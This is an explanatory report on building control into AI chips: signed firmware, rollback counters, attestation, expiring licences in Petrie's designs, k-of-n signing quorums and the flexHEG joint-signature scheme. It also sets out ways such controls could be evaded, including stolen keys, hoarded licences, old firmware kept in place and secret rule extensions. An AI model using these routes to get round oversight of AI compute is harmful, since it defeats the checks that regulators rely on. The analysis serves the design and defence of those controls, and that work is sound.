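# Signing authorities, expiring licences and remote updates for AI chips with built-in controls

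## What the controls are and who signs for them

AI chips are processors designed for the very large calculations used to train and run AI systems. The powerful ones sit in data centres, often by the thousand, and Nvidia designs most of them. Governments have so far controlled them mainly at the border, through export licences, which leaves a gap once a chip has crossed. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that neither exporters nor US Department of Commerce officials had a reliable way to find out who possessed an exported chip.

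Several groups of researchers have proposed closing the gap by building part of the control into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that report how much work they have done, prove where they are, connect only to a limited number of other chips, or stop without a valid licence. A licence here is a signed digital message that lets a particular chip run for a limited time or amount of work. It is separate from an export licence, which is a government's permission to ship the chip abroad. In early December 2026, there appears to have been no general legal requirement for AI chips to have such a digital licence.

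All of these controls need someone to sign for them. A chip can check that a message has a valid signature from the right key, but it cannot judge whether a new limit is wise or whether the official who ordered it acted lawfully. A device's signing authority is the body or bodies whose signature it requires before it accepts firmware, a licence or a rule. An estate is all the deployed devices that trust the same signing keys.

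A digital signature uses a pair of very large numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. To sign a file, the signer's computer reduces it to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the file and signature belong together, and the check fails if a single character of the file changes. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate the private key from the public one. A valid signature therefore proves that someone used the private key on exactly this file, but not that they had any right to use the key or that the file is harmless.

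### One chip, from power-on

The H100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation. When it powers on, a small security processor inside it starts first, from read-only memory and independently of the server's main processor, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The server's driver, which lets the operating system control the chip, then sends the security processor a message with the location of the next piece of firmware (the chip's internal software), a hash of it, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which then checks and loads the larger program that manages the whole chip. This sequence, in which each stage checks the next before starting it, is called secure boot.

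A public key that arrives with the firmware proves little by itself, since a forger could send his own key with his own firmware. The chip needs an unalterable way to check that the key is the right one. Nvidia leaves much of the H100's interior undocumented, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) complain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, but it describes a common arrangement for its BlueField network processors. The chip holds a hash of the right public key in fuses, tiny elements that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can reset, and the read-only code compares the incoming key with that hash before relying on it. If any check fails, start-up halts or the device enters a special state. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, state that chips of the Hopper and Blackwell generations run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Gu and colleagues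 found that much of that firmware comes bundled with ordinary driver releases, so a data centre that updates its drivers also updates the software inside its chips.

Secure boot alone doesn't prevent a return to old firmware, because old signatures stay valid. If Nvidia fixes a security hole in a new version, an attacker could reinstall the previous version, which still has a genuine signature. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter in the device that can only increase. Nvidia's *Ratcheting* describes how this works on the company's automotive platform. Each firmware file has a version number inside its signed part, and the chip compares that number with a counter in fuses. Start-up aborts if the file's number is lower than the counter. Otherwise the firmware runs, and a higher number allows the counter to move up.

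Some of these counters have only 32 fuses that the device's builder can set after sale, one for each step, so the steps can run out. An attacker could also disable the chip by pushing the counter beyond the version number of every existing firmware file, leaving no firmware the chip could run. Nvidia calls this "malicious over-ratcheting". On devices in security mode, the start-up code locks the fuses before the operating system takes over.

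The checks described so far all take place inside the machine. In attestation, a device gives others a signed report of its identity and the firmware it is running. Gu and colleagues traced the procedure on an H100. The factory burns a unique secret key into each chip. At start-up the chip combines that key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign the report. A checking program on the customer's side first verifies a chain of five certificates leading to Nvidia's root certificate, and queries an online Nvidia service to find out whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the hashes in the report, up to 64 of them, with reference values fetched from another Nvidia service. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same dependence on the manufacturer for the next generation of chips.

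Attestation can therefore expose firmware that Nvidia did not approve, but not harmful firmware that it did, because that firmware would match the reference values.

Another difficulty with using these functions for control is that Nvidia built them to protect a customer's data from whoever runs the server. Both Nvidia's white paper and Gu and colleagues exclude denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks from the threats the design has to meet. A chip that enforces rules on its own user has to resist someone who has it in hand and may have years to work on it, so O'Gara and colleagues treat users as possible attackers. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden the hardware.

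### Signing firmware, issuing licences, changing rules

Nvidia signs the firmware on today's H100, and the chip's normal start-up involves neither expiring licences nor remote updates. The proposals would add both. The cryptography doesn't require the same body to sign firmware, issue licences and control updates, but it matters a good deal whether one body does all three.

Authority to sign firmware is usually the broadest signing power. If the code that checks licences and applies rules is firmware, a dishonest firmware signer can replace it with code that skips the licence check or ignores the rules. The signer could also release firmware that copies out users' data or permanently stops the chip from starting. A designer can narrow this power by putting the licence check into fixed circuits or into a separate security module with its own keys. *Secure, Governable Chips* sketches such a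 module, which would block a chip unless its firmware was up to date and, if the policy required a licence, the licence was current. Either the manufacturer or a regulator could issue the licence.

A licence issuer has cruder control over a chip. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues summarise, the chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify, and each licence names one device and has a serial number, so an operator cannot forge a licence or use it twice. A dishonest issuer could stop a competitor's chips by refusing to renew their licences, or secretly keep renewing a smuggler's, but it could not read anyone's data or change what a chip does while it runs. A refusal also takes time to have an effect, because a licence already in the chip normally remains valid until the chip has used it up. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, in which customers buy licences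 to unlock functions of processors they already own.

The third power is to change the ruleset, the signed set of rules that a chip enforces on the computations it runs. CNAS's working paper gives the simple example of a cap on how many chips may exchange data at high speed, which the exporter could adjust after sale as AI methods change. Whoever can sign a new value for that cap can raise it for a friend or lower it until a rival's data centre is useless for training large models. A dishonest rule-maker can do more harm with a ruleset that can single out particular owners or kinds of work than with one that has a single adjustable number. Under flexHEG, a proposal covered in later chapters, chips would accept new rules only if several states or blocs signed them jointly.

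A chip's owner may also have to approve firmware updates. The Caliptra specification from the CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware project to which AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed, provides for two signatures on firmware. The manufacturer signs to vouch for the firmware, and the owner signs to authorise the update. This protects owners against changes forced from outside, but it also lets them keep the old version when a government wants to tighten a rule. Some proposals therefore set an update lifetime, the period after which installed firmware or rules expire unless someone renews or replaces them. An owner could still decline an update, but could not keep using the old version indefinitely without a renewal.

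### How many must sign

A single key holder can be robbed, bribed or ordered to sign. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any change to their controls unless several international parties agreed to it, which might make it harder for one government to abuse the controls. This is a form of k-of-n quorum, in which at least k of the n key holders must act before a signature is valid.

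An attacker needs k holders to obtain a false signature, and can corrupt them, deceive them or steal their keys. Blocking a true signature requires at least n − k + 1 of the n holders to be unable or unwilling to sign, leaving fewer than the k needed.

| Quorum | Holders needed for a false signature (k) | Holders who can block a true one (n − k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
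| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

With n holders, the number needed to forge a signature and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1, so making forgery harder without adding holders makes blocking easier. Moving from 2 of 3 to 3 of 3 forces a thief to reach every holder, but one lost key, or one government with a grievance, is then enough to halt everything. Adding holders can raise both numbers (3 of 5 takes three to forge and three to block), but it also means more people and sites to guard. This arithmetic assumes that the holders are separate, and three keys in the same model of safe, or three holders under the same court, may in practice count as one.

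Engineers can build a quorum in several ways, and the differences matter when something goes wrong. In the most transparent one, the chip holds all n public keys, or a hash of them, and accepts a file only if it finds valid signatures from k different keys. Anyone can see afterwards who signed. Caliptra's pair of signatures works this way, as a 2-of-2 quorum with fixed roles. The drawback is that the list of members is stored in the device, where it can be awkward to change. CHIPS Alliance lists fuses for cancelling a manufacturer's keys, but only four for one common type of signature.

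Secret sharing splits a single private key among several holders. In a 2-of-3 split, the key can be pictured as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key. Real schemes use modular arithmetic and, when k shares are needed, a curve that k points determine. The method works well for storing a backup but is flawed for signing, because the holders must combine their shares on some machine, which then holds the whole key. Whoever controls that machine can copy the key and sign alone from then on.

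In threshold signing, each holder computes a partial result with its own share of the key, and the partial results combine into one signature without anyone assembling the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024; RFC 9591) specifies one such method. The signers first exchange one-time commitments and then each contribute a share of the signature. Its stated aims are redundancy and wider distribution of trust. The device needs only one public key and checks one ordinary signature.

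A drawback of that simplicity is that the signature does not show which holders took part. If one machine generated the key and dealt out the shares, the whole key also existed on that machine at one point. And FROST produces Schnorr signatures, whereas the H100's security processor checks RSA signatures, so Nvidia would have to build in a new check or use a threshold method for RSA.

### Capture, outage and bad updates

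Three dangers recur in every proposal and case that follows. The first is capture, in which someone who should not control a signing authority gains control of it through theft, deception, collusion, infiltration or legal order. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the power to stop chips would attract attackers even if the authority never abused it. They also recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls. It never came into wide use, partly because people feared this kind of access.

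An outage occurs when a signature that chips need does not arrive. The signature holders may have lost their keys or be in dispute, or the network may be down. If a required signature is missing or out of date, a chip designed to fail closed stops working, while one designed to fail open keeps running. Failing open lets honest users keep working during an outage, but it also gives dishonest users a reason to cut the connection.

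The remaining danger is a malicious or faulty update, meaning firmware or rules with a valid signature that do harm once installed. CNAS's working paper counts forcing users to install security fixes as an advantage of expiring licences. But expiring licences would also force users to install a bad version on every chip in the estate. Rollback protection can then make repair harder, because once the counter has risen the last good version will no longer start. The authority has to write, test and sign a new one while the chips stand idle. A larger quorum gives little protection here, because all n holders may sign an honest mistake in good faith unless some of them have the skill and time to test what they sign.

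## Chips that stop without a fresh licence: Petrie's two designs

The most detailed published plans for a chip with an expiring licence come from James Petrie. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes putting the licence check in firmware, so that chips already in data centres could receive it as an update. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks into the circuits of a new chip. The second design is much harder to tamper with, but it gives whoever holds the licence keys just as much power as the first, and a stolen or lost key can do more lasting damage.

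### A licence, a meter and a throttle

Petrie took the idea of an expiring licence from two January 2024 reports. In one, *Secure, Governable Chips*, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS suggested introducing such licences first through a firmware update for chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. They also suggested linking each chip's digital licence to the terms of its export licence.

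The other report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, is by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. According to O'Gara and colleagues, it divides the mechanism into three parts: a licence that states how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

The choice of meter determines what the licence limits. Counting arithmetic operations limits computation, while counting the data sent between chips mainly limits work spread over many machines, such as training a large model, because a chip working alone sends little. Clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's circuits, roughly measure how long the chip has been running. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and he only wanted to switch chips on or off. A chip probably also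 has several clocks, and a disagreement between them could reveal tampering.

Throttling can be mild or severe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 kinds of hardware control, reports that a chip without a licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance under the RAND scheme. Ten thousand smuggled chips would then do the work of a hundred. Petrie's chips would stop computing altogether without a licence.

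### The firmware design, step by step

In the 2024 design, a licence is a small file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity number of one chip, and a serial number for the licence. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The file can reach the chip by any route, and the chip needs no live connection to the regulator, hence the name "offline licensing".

When the chip has finished secure boot, it looks in its memory for a licence and makes four checks:

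- The device number in the licence matches the chip's own.
- The serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
- The allowance is a reasonable number, for example not a negative one.
- The signature is valid under the regulator's public key, which is part of the chip's firmware.

If the chip has no valid licence, it sends an error message requesting more licences and does no computing until a valid one arrives. If a licence passes, the chip first records the serial number in secure memory, then adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down as the clock ticks, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and checks for another licence. Petrie would ideally let the chip store several licences, so that it could go from one to the next without interrupting its owner's work.

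Because the chip marks a licence as used at the start, any unused allowance is lost if the power is cut. Saving it would require memory that only the chip can rewrite, which many chips may not have.

A licence of this kind has no expiry date. The chip uses up its allowance only while it is running, so a chip left in a warehouse with a few unused licences would still work a year later.

The serial number check would also accept a licence with the highest possible number, and no later licence could then pass, because none could have a higher number. A dishonest issuer or a clerical error could disable a chip this way, much as pushing a firmware counter too far would, at least until the manufacturer released firmware with a different rule. A limit on how far the number may jump would prevent this, but Petrie's four checks don't include one.

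Petrie guessed that a first version would take three months to develop and a more robust one six. He thought this would probably be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because checking a licence does not require recognising what kind of work the chip is doing. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 already lists secure boot and rollback protection, but not how much secure memory is left for recording used licences.

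### How long the memory lasts

That leftover memory could decide how long the chip works. Petrie suggests recording licences in spare fuses, the same one-time memory that holds the firmware counter, and guesses that "10s or 100s" of bits might be free. His example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. The calculation below is illustrative and assumes a chip that runs without a break at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second:

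10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 100 bits can accept 100 licences in its lifetime, which together last about 681 days, or 1.9 years. The chip then cannot record another licence and stops, even if its owner has obeyed every rule. For 100 bits to last five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, or about 2.7 × 10^15 cycles.

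| One-time bits free | Working life with 6.8-day licences | Licence length needed for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 years | 61 days |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 18 days |
| 300 | 5.6 years | 6 days |

Restarts shorten these lifetimes because each one wastes the rest of a licence. A chip with 18-day licences that restarts every ten days would use up its 100 bits in about 2.7 years. False alarms from tampering sensors would also shorten a chip's life, because Petrie would have the chip discard its remaining allowance when its meters disagree.

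He would remedy the shortage by issuing larger licences, which would help honest users through an outage but also delay any shutdown. For chips without suitable memory, he describes another method, in which the chip generates a random number each time it starts and the regulator signs that number along with the permission to run. An old licence will not match a new random number, so the chip needs no record of old licences, but it does need an answer from the regulator at every start.

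### Leaked keys, hoarded licences and isolated sites

Anyone who obtained the regulator's private key could write valid licences for every chip that trusts it. To reduce this risk, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or perhaps from two-thirds of an approved group, such as two out of three. He leaves open who the regulators should be, but would rather not have manufacturers decide on licences, because they might approve a customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. Manufacturers could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved.

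The manufacturer can still override the regulator in this design, because the regulator's public key sits inside firmware that the manufacturer signs. A new release could contain a different public key, or accept one signature where the old release required two. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could issue such a release too. Petrie recognises this danger, and adds that a bribed or planted employee could introduce a back door without stealing anything. Yet he proposes multiple signers only for licences, not for firmware. The system is therefore only as secure as one company's signing process, however many regulators sign the licences, and a government that can give that company orders may not need the regulators' signatures.

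The same arrangement lets the manufacturer replace a leaked regulator key by releasing firmware with a new public key. Chips that install it and raise their rollback counters will reject licences signed with the leaked key. But this works only if owners install the update, and a smuggler with a supply of forged licences has a strong incentive to keep the old firmware, which still accepts them.

Owners might also save up genuine licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie's answer is attestation, in which the chip would have to report which licences it had used, and only then would the regulator issue more. The regulator could then limit how many unused licences each chip had at once. An owner with four unused 18-day licences could keep a chip running for at least 72 days after a refusal, and for longer if it ran only part of the time.

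Some data centres are air-gapped, meaning their machines have no connection to outside networks. An operator there could send the regulator a list of its chips' device numbers, most simply by email, and then carry the signed licences into the data centre. If the regulator also wanted proof that the old licences were gone, the operator would have to carry attestation reports out.

None of this stops someone who attacks the hardware itself. Petrie accepts that a physical attack could interfere with the meter, the memory or the halting mechanism. He relies on the cost of repeating delicate work on thousands of chips, and on unannounced inspections where regulators can make them.

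### Thousands of switches in one chip

The 2025 design spreads the licence check across the chip. Thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, would each control a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. Each block works as a dead man's switch, permitting its operation only while it has a current allowance. Petrie chose this over an "off" signal because nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place.

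Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce or challenge. The chip collects the challenges from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authoriser, which signs them and returns the licences. Each block checks the signature on its own challenge and raises its allowance. The allowance falls by one with every operation the block authorises, and when it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

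The random challenge replaces the one-time bits. A block can detect an old licence without storing a record of it, because the old licence was issued for a different challenge. Petrie estimates the chance that a new challenge repeats any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 10^-25. Each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the transistors on a chip the size of the H100, which has 80 billion.

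An attacker has to defeat one check to tamper with the firmware design, but the block design has thousands of physically separate circuits to get past, each next to working logic that the attacker must not damage. On the most advanced chips, the parts are too small for most common circuit-editing tools to resolve. The main version of the block also stores only a public key, so it contains no secret to extract. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more. With 10,000 blocks in each chip, an attacker would have to alter up to 100 million circuits to use 10,000 chips.

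Adding more blocks helps less if they share a weakness. A logical flaw in a common design would affect every block, and an unguarded path through the chip would bypass them all. Petrie therefore recommends auditing the layout and mixing block types. One type would count licences in about 2,000 one-time bits, enough for a daily licence over five years. Another would use secret keys shared with the authoriser, in case quantum computers break today's public-key signatures. A third would need no cryptography, only a long list of secret bits, and each licence would have to contain some of them.

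These variants lose some of the main version's advantages. If a chip counts licences, its challenges are predictable, so the authoriser could sign licences in advance and an owner could again stockpile them. If it uses shared secrets, a physical attacker could try to extract them, although Petrie would make them different in every block. Shared secrets would also require the authoriser to guard a database that a thief could use to make licences.

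Ansari raises a different objection, that the blocks are spread across the chip and exposed, with no tamper-proof boundary around them. The flexHEG proposal would instead put its controls in one processor inside a protective enclosure, which is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure. The people who design or manufacture the chip could compromise either arrangement. Petrie suggests taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips to detect anything they might have hidden.

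### The keys behind the switches

All this redundancy is inside the chip. If thousands of blocks check licences against the same public key, anyone with the matching private key can sign licences that all of them accept, without touching the hardware. Whoever controls the authoriser can also stop every block by withholding new licences.

Petrie hard-wires the public key into the circuit during manufacture, and the blocks treat everything outside themselves, including the firmware, as untrusted. The manufacturer's firmware signers therefore could not install another regulator's key or create a licence. They could still stop a chip with new firmware, for example by having it fail to pass on the chip's challenges.

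The drawback is that nobody can replace a hard-wired key after a theft. The thief could license every chip that accepts the key for as long as those chips last. If every copy of the private key were destroyed, the chips would stop when their allowances ran out and never start again. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using hardware security modules, which are protected devices that sign without releasing the key. He also suggests a quorum, and different keys for different batches of chips so that each key would control fewer chips. The pattern used to manufacture the chip fixes the key, so each new key requires a new pattern, and the batches may well be large.

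In Petrie's main design, the blocks check ECDSA signatures, a widely used type. FROST does not produce these, so a quorum would need another threshold method. Its members could later divide the same private key into new shares for new members without changing the chips. But if enough former members kept their old shares, they could still sign together, and the chips could not reject their signatures.

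Random challenges also make chips depend more closely on the authoriser. Under the firmware design, a regulator can sign months of licences in advance. With random challenges, it cannot sign a licence until the chip has produced a challenge. This prevents most stockpiling, but it also means that a data centre recovering from a power cut needs fresh licences before any of its chips can work. For network failures, Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers in an emergency. The longer licences only help chips that are still running, because a chip that loses power also loses its allowance and has to wait for a new licence to arrive by satellite or courier.

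The number of signatures is another difficulty. To estimate how often challenges might repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences a day per block. If each block needs its own signature, that is two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. A million chips on 6.8-day firmware licences would need fewer than two a second.

No official could examine requests arriving at that rate. Unless designers found a way for one signature to cover many challenges, computers would have to sign automatically for every chip on an approved list. Anyone who could alter the list would then have much of the key's power without stealing the key. A quorum would protect against this only if its members kept separate lists and each checked every request against their own.

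Each renewal also requires about 10 kB of data per chip to leave the building. Petrie acknowledges that this may worry operators, particularly at air-gapped sites. The challenges are random numbers, which look like encrypted data, so an inspector could not easily tell whether a modified chip was sending out challenges or secrets. For 10,000 chips the total would be around 100 MB. That is much smaller than a large AI model, which can run to hundreds of gigabytes, but more than enough for passwords and encryption keys.

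Petrie also suggests later versions in which a licence would permit only a particular model or approved kind of work, and the blocks would record what they had allowed. The licence issuer could then decide what a chip was used for as well as whether it ran. Petrie mentions approval by several independent parties as another possible extension, but does not say who they would be or how they would settle a disagreement.

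### Prototypes and criticism since 2025

Neither of Petrie's papers reports a deployed system. In April 2026 Ansari rated both hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", a grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, so they could miss confidential work inside chip companies. Ansari also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that such controls, once developed, would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

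The closest public work to a prototype appears to be a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani wrote a kill switch in the code that engineers use to specify circuits, and verified it on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit recognised a signal from a trusted monitor and rejected repeated signals. Authenticating each signal took about 1,376 clock cycles, which is less than a millionth of a second at 1.7 GHz.

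Forzani's switch stops the chip when a signal arrives, whereas Petrie's blocks stop when no licence arrives. An operator could therefore keep a chip with Forzani's switch running by keeping the signal out. Forzani tried to hide the signal inside ordinary sentences, but found that statistical analysis could identify them. The thesis shows that an authenticated switch can be small and fast. It does not test thousands of blocks on a commercial chip, or the office that would issue their licences.

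In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues (2026) object to shutting down the whole chip, arguing that this also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. They instead simulated small circuits that restrict a chip's access to its own memory. On a simulated Nvidia A100, shrinking one shared memory store to an eighth of its size cut speed by up to 80% in calculations typical of a language model processing a prompt, but had almost no effect on those typical of generating the answer. Slowing the same store down had the opposite pattern, with the larger loss of speed in generating the answer.

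A missing or mistaken signature would do less harm if it only slowed the chip instead of stopping it. Someone would still have to order the slowdown, and Ma and Forzani leave open how to detect danger and which trusted authority might send the command.

Proposals for using such controls have grown more ambitious. Petrie's first paper was mainly about export controls, and in 2025 the US congressman Bill Foster planned a bill that might stop chips from starting in restricted countries, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats offline licensing as a "pause button" that a national regulator or treaty body could use to halt large-scale AI development on chips already in use. The licences would then have to cover law-abiding owners as well as smugglers, and one authority's mistake or abuse would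 affect all of them.

Nvidia objects in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that kill switches create single points of failure. Some supporters of governing AI through hardware share part of this concern. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that officials or companies could use hardware controls against legitimate researchers, commercial competitors or political opponents. It argues that no government, vendor or regulator should have sole authority over these controls.

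Ansari likewise expects many states to reject a system in which one authority can disable their chips. But Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as "speculative", one grade below the rating for the off-switch. Nobody has built a prototype, and open questions include who should choose the signatories, how they should manage their keys, and what a chip should do when one of them doesn't respond.

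## Rules changed only by joint signature: the flexHEG proposal

In both of Petrie's licensing designs, a single regulator could stop every chip by withholding its signature. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a proposal he helped to write, would divide that power among rival states. The researcher David Dalrymple, better known as davidad, came up with the idea, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) worked out a first design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency then commissioned a longer, three-part report, published in April 2025.

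*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of those parts, describes the hardware. Each AI chip would sit with its memory inside a sealed enclosure, next to a smaller guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could keep records, encrypt results or block a computation. If sensors detected tampering with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and, optionally, disable the chip permanently. The design would be open source, so that each state could look for back doors. The guarantee processor could either just report on the chip's work or enforce a ruleset. If it enforces a ruleset, someone must be able to change that ruleset on chips already in use.

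### How a chip counts signatures

The second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), sets out the check in a few lines of code. The guarantee processor uses the most transparent kind of quorum, in which the device holds every signer's public key and checks each signature separately. It skips any signer who is not on its list or whom it has already counted, and accepts the update once it has found k valid signatures.

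The code only counts signatures, so two contradictory updates would both pass if each had enough. The device needs version numbers and rollback protection to determine which is newer.

The number of signatures required can vary with the kind of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a value within a preset range. An update could also change the list of signers or how many of them must sign later updates.

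A chip's owner can decline to install an update even if its signature is valid. This hardly matters if the chip only reports, because the report includes the rules that were in force and its reader can object to them. But if the chip is supposed to enforce the rules, an owner could avoid a stricter version by never installing it. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose an expiring licence that also specifies the oldest acceptable firmware version. The guarantee processor would stop any chip whose firmware was older.

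With three-month licences, an owner could put off a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but give operators more work. For isolated data centres, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that licences could come in often without letting secrets out.

### The basic configuration

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part, offer a simple arrangement for an international agreement, in which the expiry date is part of the update itself:

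- A new ruleset needs the signature of every approver. The approvers are major states or blocs, and the device receives their public keys during assembly.
- Each update has a limited lifetime, for example three months. When it runs out, the device locks or falls back to a more restrictive set of permitted uses, called a baseline ruleset.
- A smaller fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current update.

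Requiring unanimity protects each approver from the others. If a majority could write the rules, it could slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country, perhaps over a political quarrel or to make that country share its technology. Aarne and Petrie consider a voting system in which some states would have more votes than others and even large companies might negotiate a vote. They expect every major state to insist on enough votes to block a rule by itself. If a rule needs k of n votes to pass, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes, not the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give. Since the major states would probably end up with vetoes anyway, the basic configuration gives them vetoes from the start.

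Joint signature makes new restrictions harder to pass, because even the least worried approver must accept them. Each additional approver slows negotiations and makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate more risk than the rest. Aarne and Petrie therefore assume a small group of approvers, in which smaller states might share one collective signature.

The expiry date makes owners install new rules and bug fixes. Aarne and Petrie would start with lifetimes of perhaps a month, while the firmware is new and likely to contain mistakes, and lengthen them later.

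The flexHEG proposal also considers leaving out the expiry date and relying on attestation, with the threat of retaliation against anyone whose chips were out of date. If chips could return to old firmware, a state could show inspectors the new version and then reinstall the old one. Rollback protection would prevent this, but a state could still delay its own updates until the others had installed theirs, and for a while only that state could break the new rules.

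If all approvers have to sign each update and chips stop when the current update expires, any one approver can stop all the chips by refusing to sign. It could then demand almost anything in return for its signature. Extensions of the current update are meant to prevent this. If there are five approvers and an extension needs a majority, one approver can still block a change to the rules, but it takes three to stop the chips.

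### Five holders, with numbers

The figures below are illustrative. Suppose that each of five approvers has a 5% chance each year of losing control of its key to an attacker, and that each is unreachable 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year. Suppose also that these misfortunes strike each approver independently. An attacker who needs all five keys succeeds with a probability of 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003%. An attacker who needs any three can get exactly three, exactly four or all five:

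10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

The same method gives the chance that too few approvers are reachable to produce a signature.

| Signatures needed | Chance of capture in a year | Share of the time blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |

Going from 5 of 5 to 3 of 5 makes capture about 3,700 times as likely and a blocked quorum about 200 times less likely. Aarne and Petrie's configuration uses two rows of the table. New rules need all five signatures, so an attacker has almost no chance of imposing them. If extensions need three, the chips are rarely at risk of stopping, but an attacker still has a 0.12% chance each year of gaining enough keys to keep old rules in force. If extensions needed only one signature, that chance would be 23%.

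The 23% chance of a blocked 5 of 5 is too high if the absences are short. The approvers don't have to sign on the same day, so one whose office is closed for two weeks can sign in the third, well within a three-month lifetime. But a political refusal can last as long as the dispute behind it.

The capture figures are probably too optimistic, because they cover only one year. If stolen keys are not noticed or replaced, thefts add up. After five years, each approver has about a 23% chance of having had its key stolen. The chance that an attacker holds at least three keys is then about 8%, and the chance of holding all five is about 0.06%. A quorum of three therefore depends heavily on replacing keys regularly, even when nobody suspects a theft. The figures also assume that failures are independent, which leaves out those that hit several approvers at once. A later chapter drops that assumption.

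### Cheating with an extension or a veto

Extensions also allow a new kind of cheating. Suppose all the approvers learn of a new danger and sign a stricter ruleset. A few of them could then secretly sign an extension of the old one and use it in some of their own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists, so they would keep running under the old one, whose extension has a valid signature.

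Aarne and Petrie are more worried about a state that defeats the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign everyone else's updates. If the rules could not be extended, the other states' chips would stop when their rules expired, while the cheating state's chips kept working. Extensions would let the others keep going, but only under the old limits. The cheating state could veto any loosening that would let them catch up, and any repair to the flaw it had found.

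Requiring fewer signatures for repairs would make them harder to block, but it could also let through rule changes labelled as repairs. A guarantee processor cannot tell the two apart unless the rules are in a separate part of the system that repairs cannot change. Petrie and Aarne's example of varying thresholds instead requires more signatures for changes to the whole system. That is safer against capture, but it leaves urgent repairs open to a veto.

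#### Requiring more signatures for an extension

The simplest remedy for secret extensions is to require more approvers to sign them. If only one of three approvers had to sign, any of them could cheat alone. If two had to sign, two would have to conspire to cheat, but the same two could also refuse to extend the current rules and make demands of the third. If all three had to sign, no one could extend the rules secretly, but any one of them could again stop every chip. Aarne and Petrie mention that some people might welcome some hostage-taking, because it could help weaker parties get a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules.

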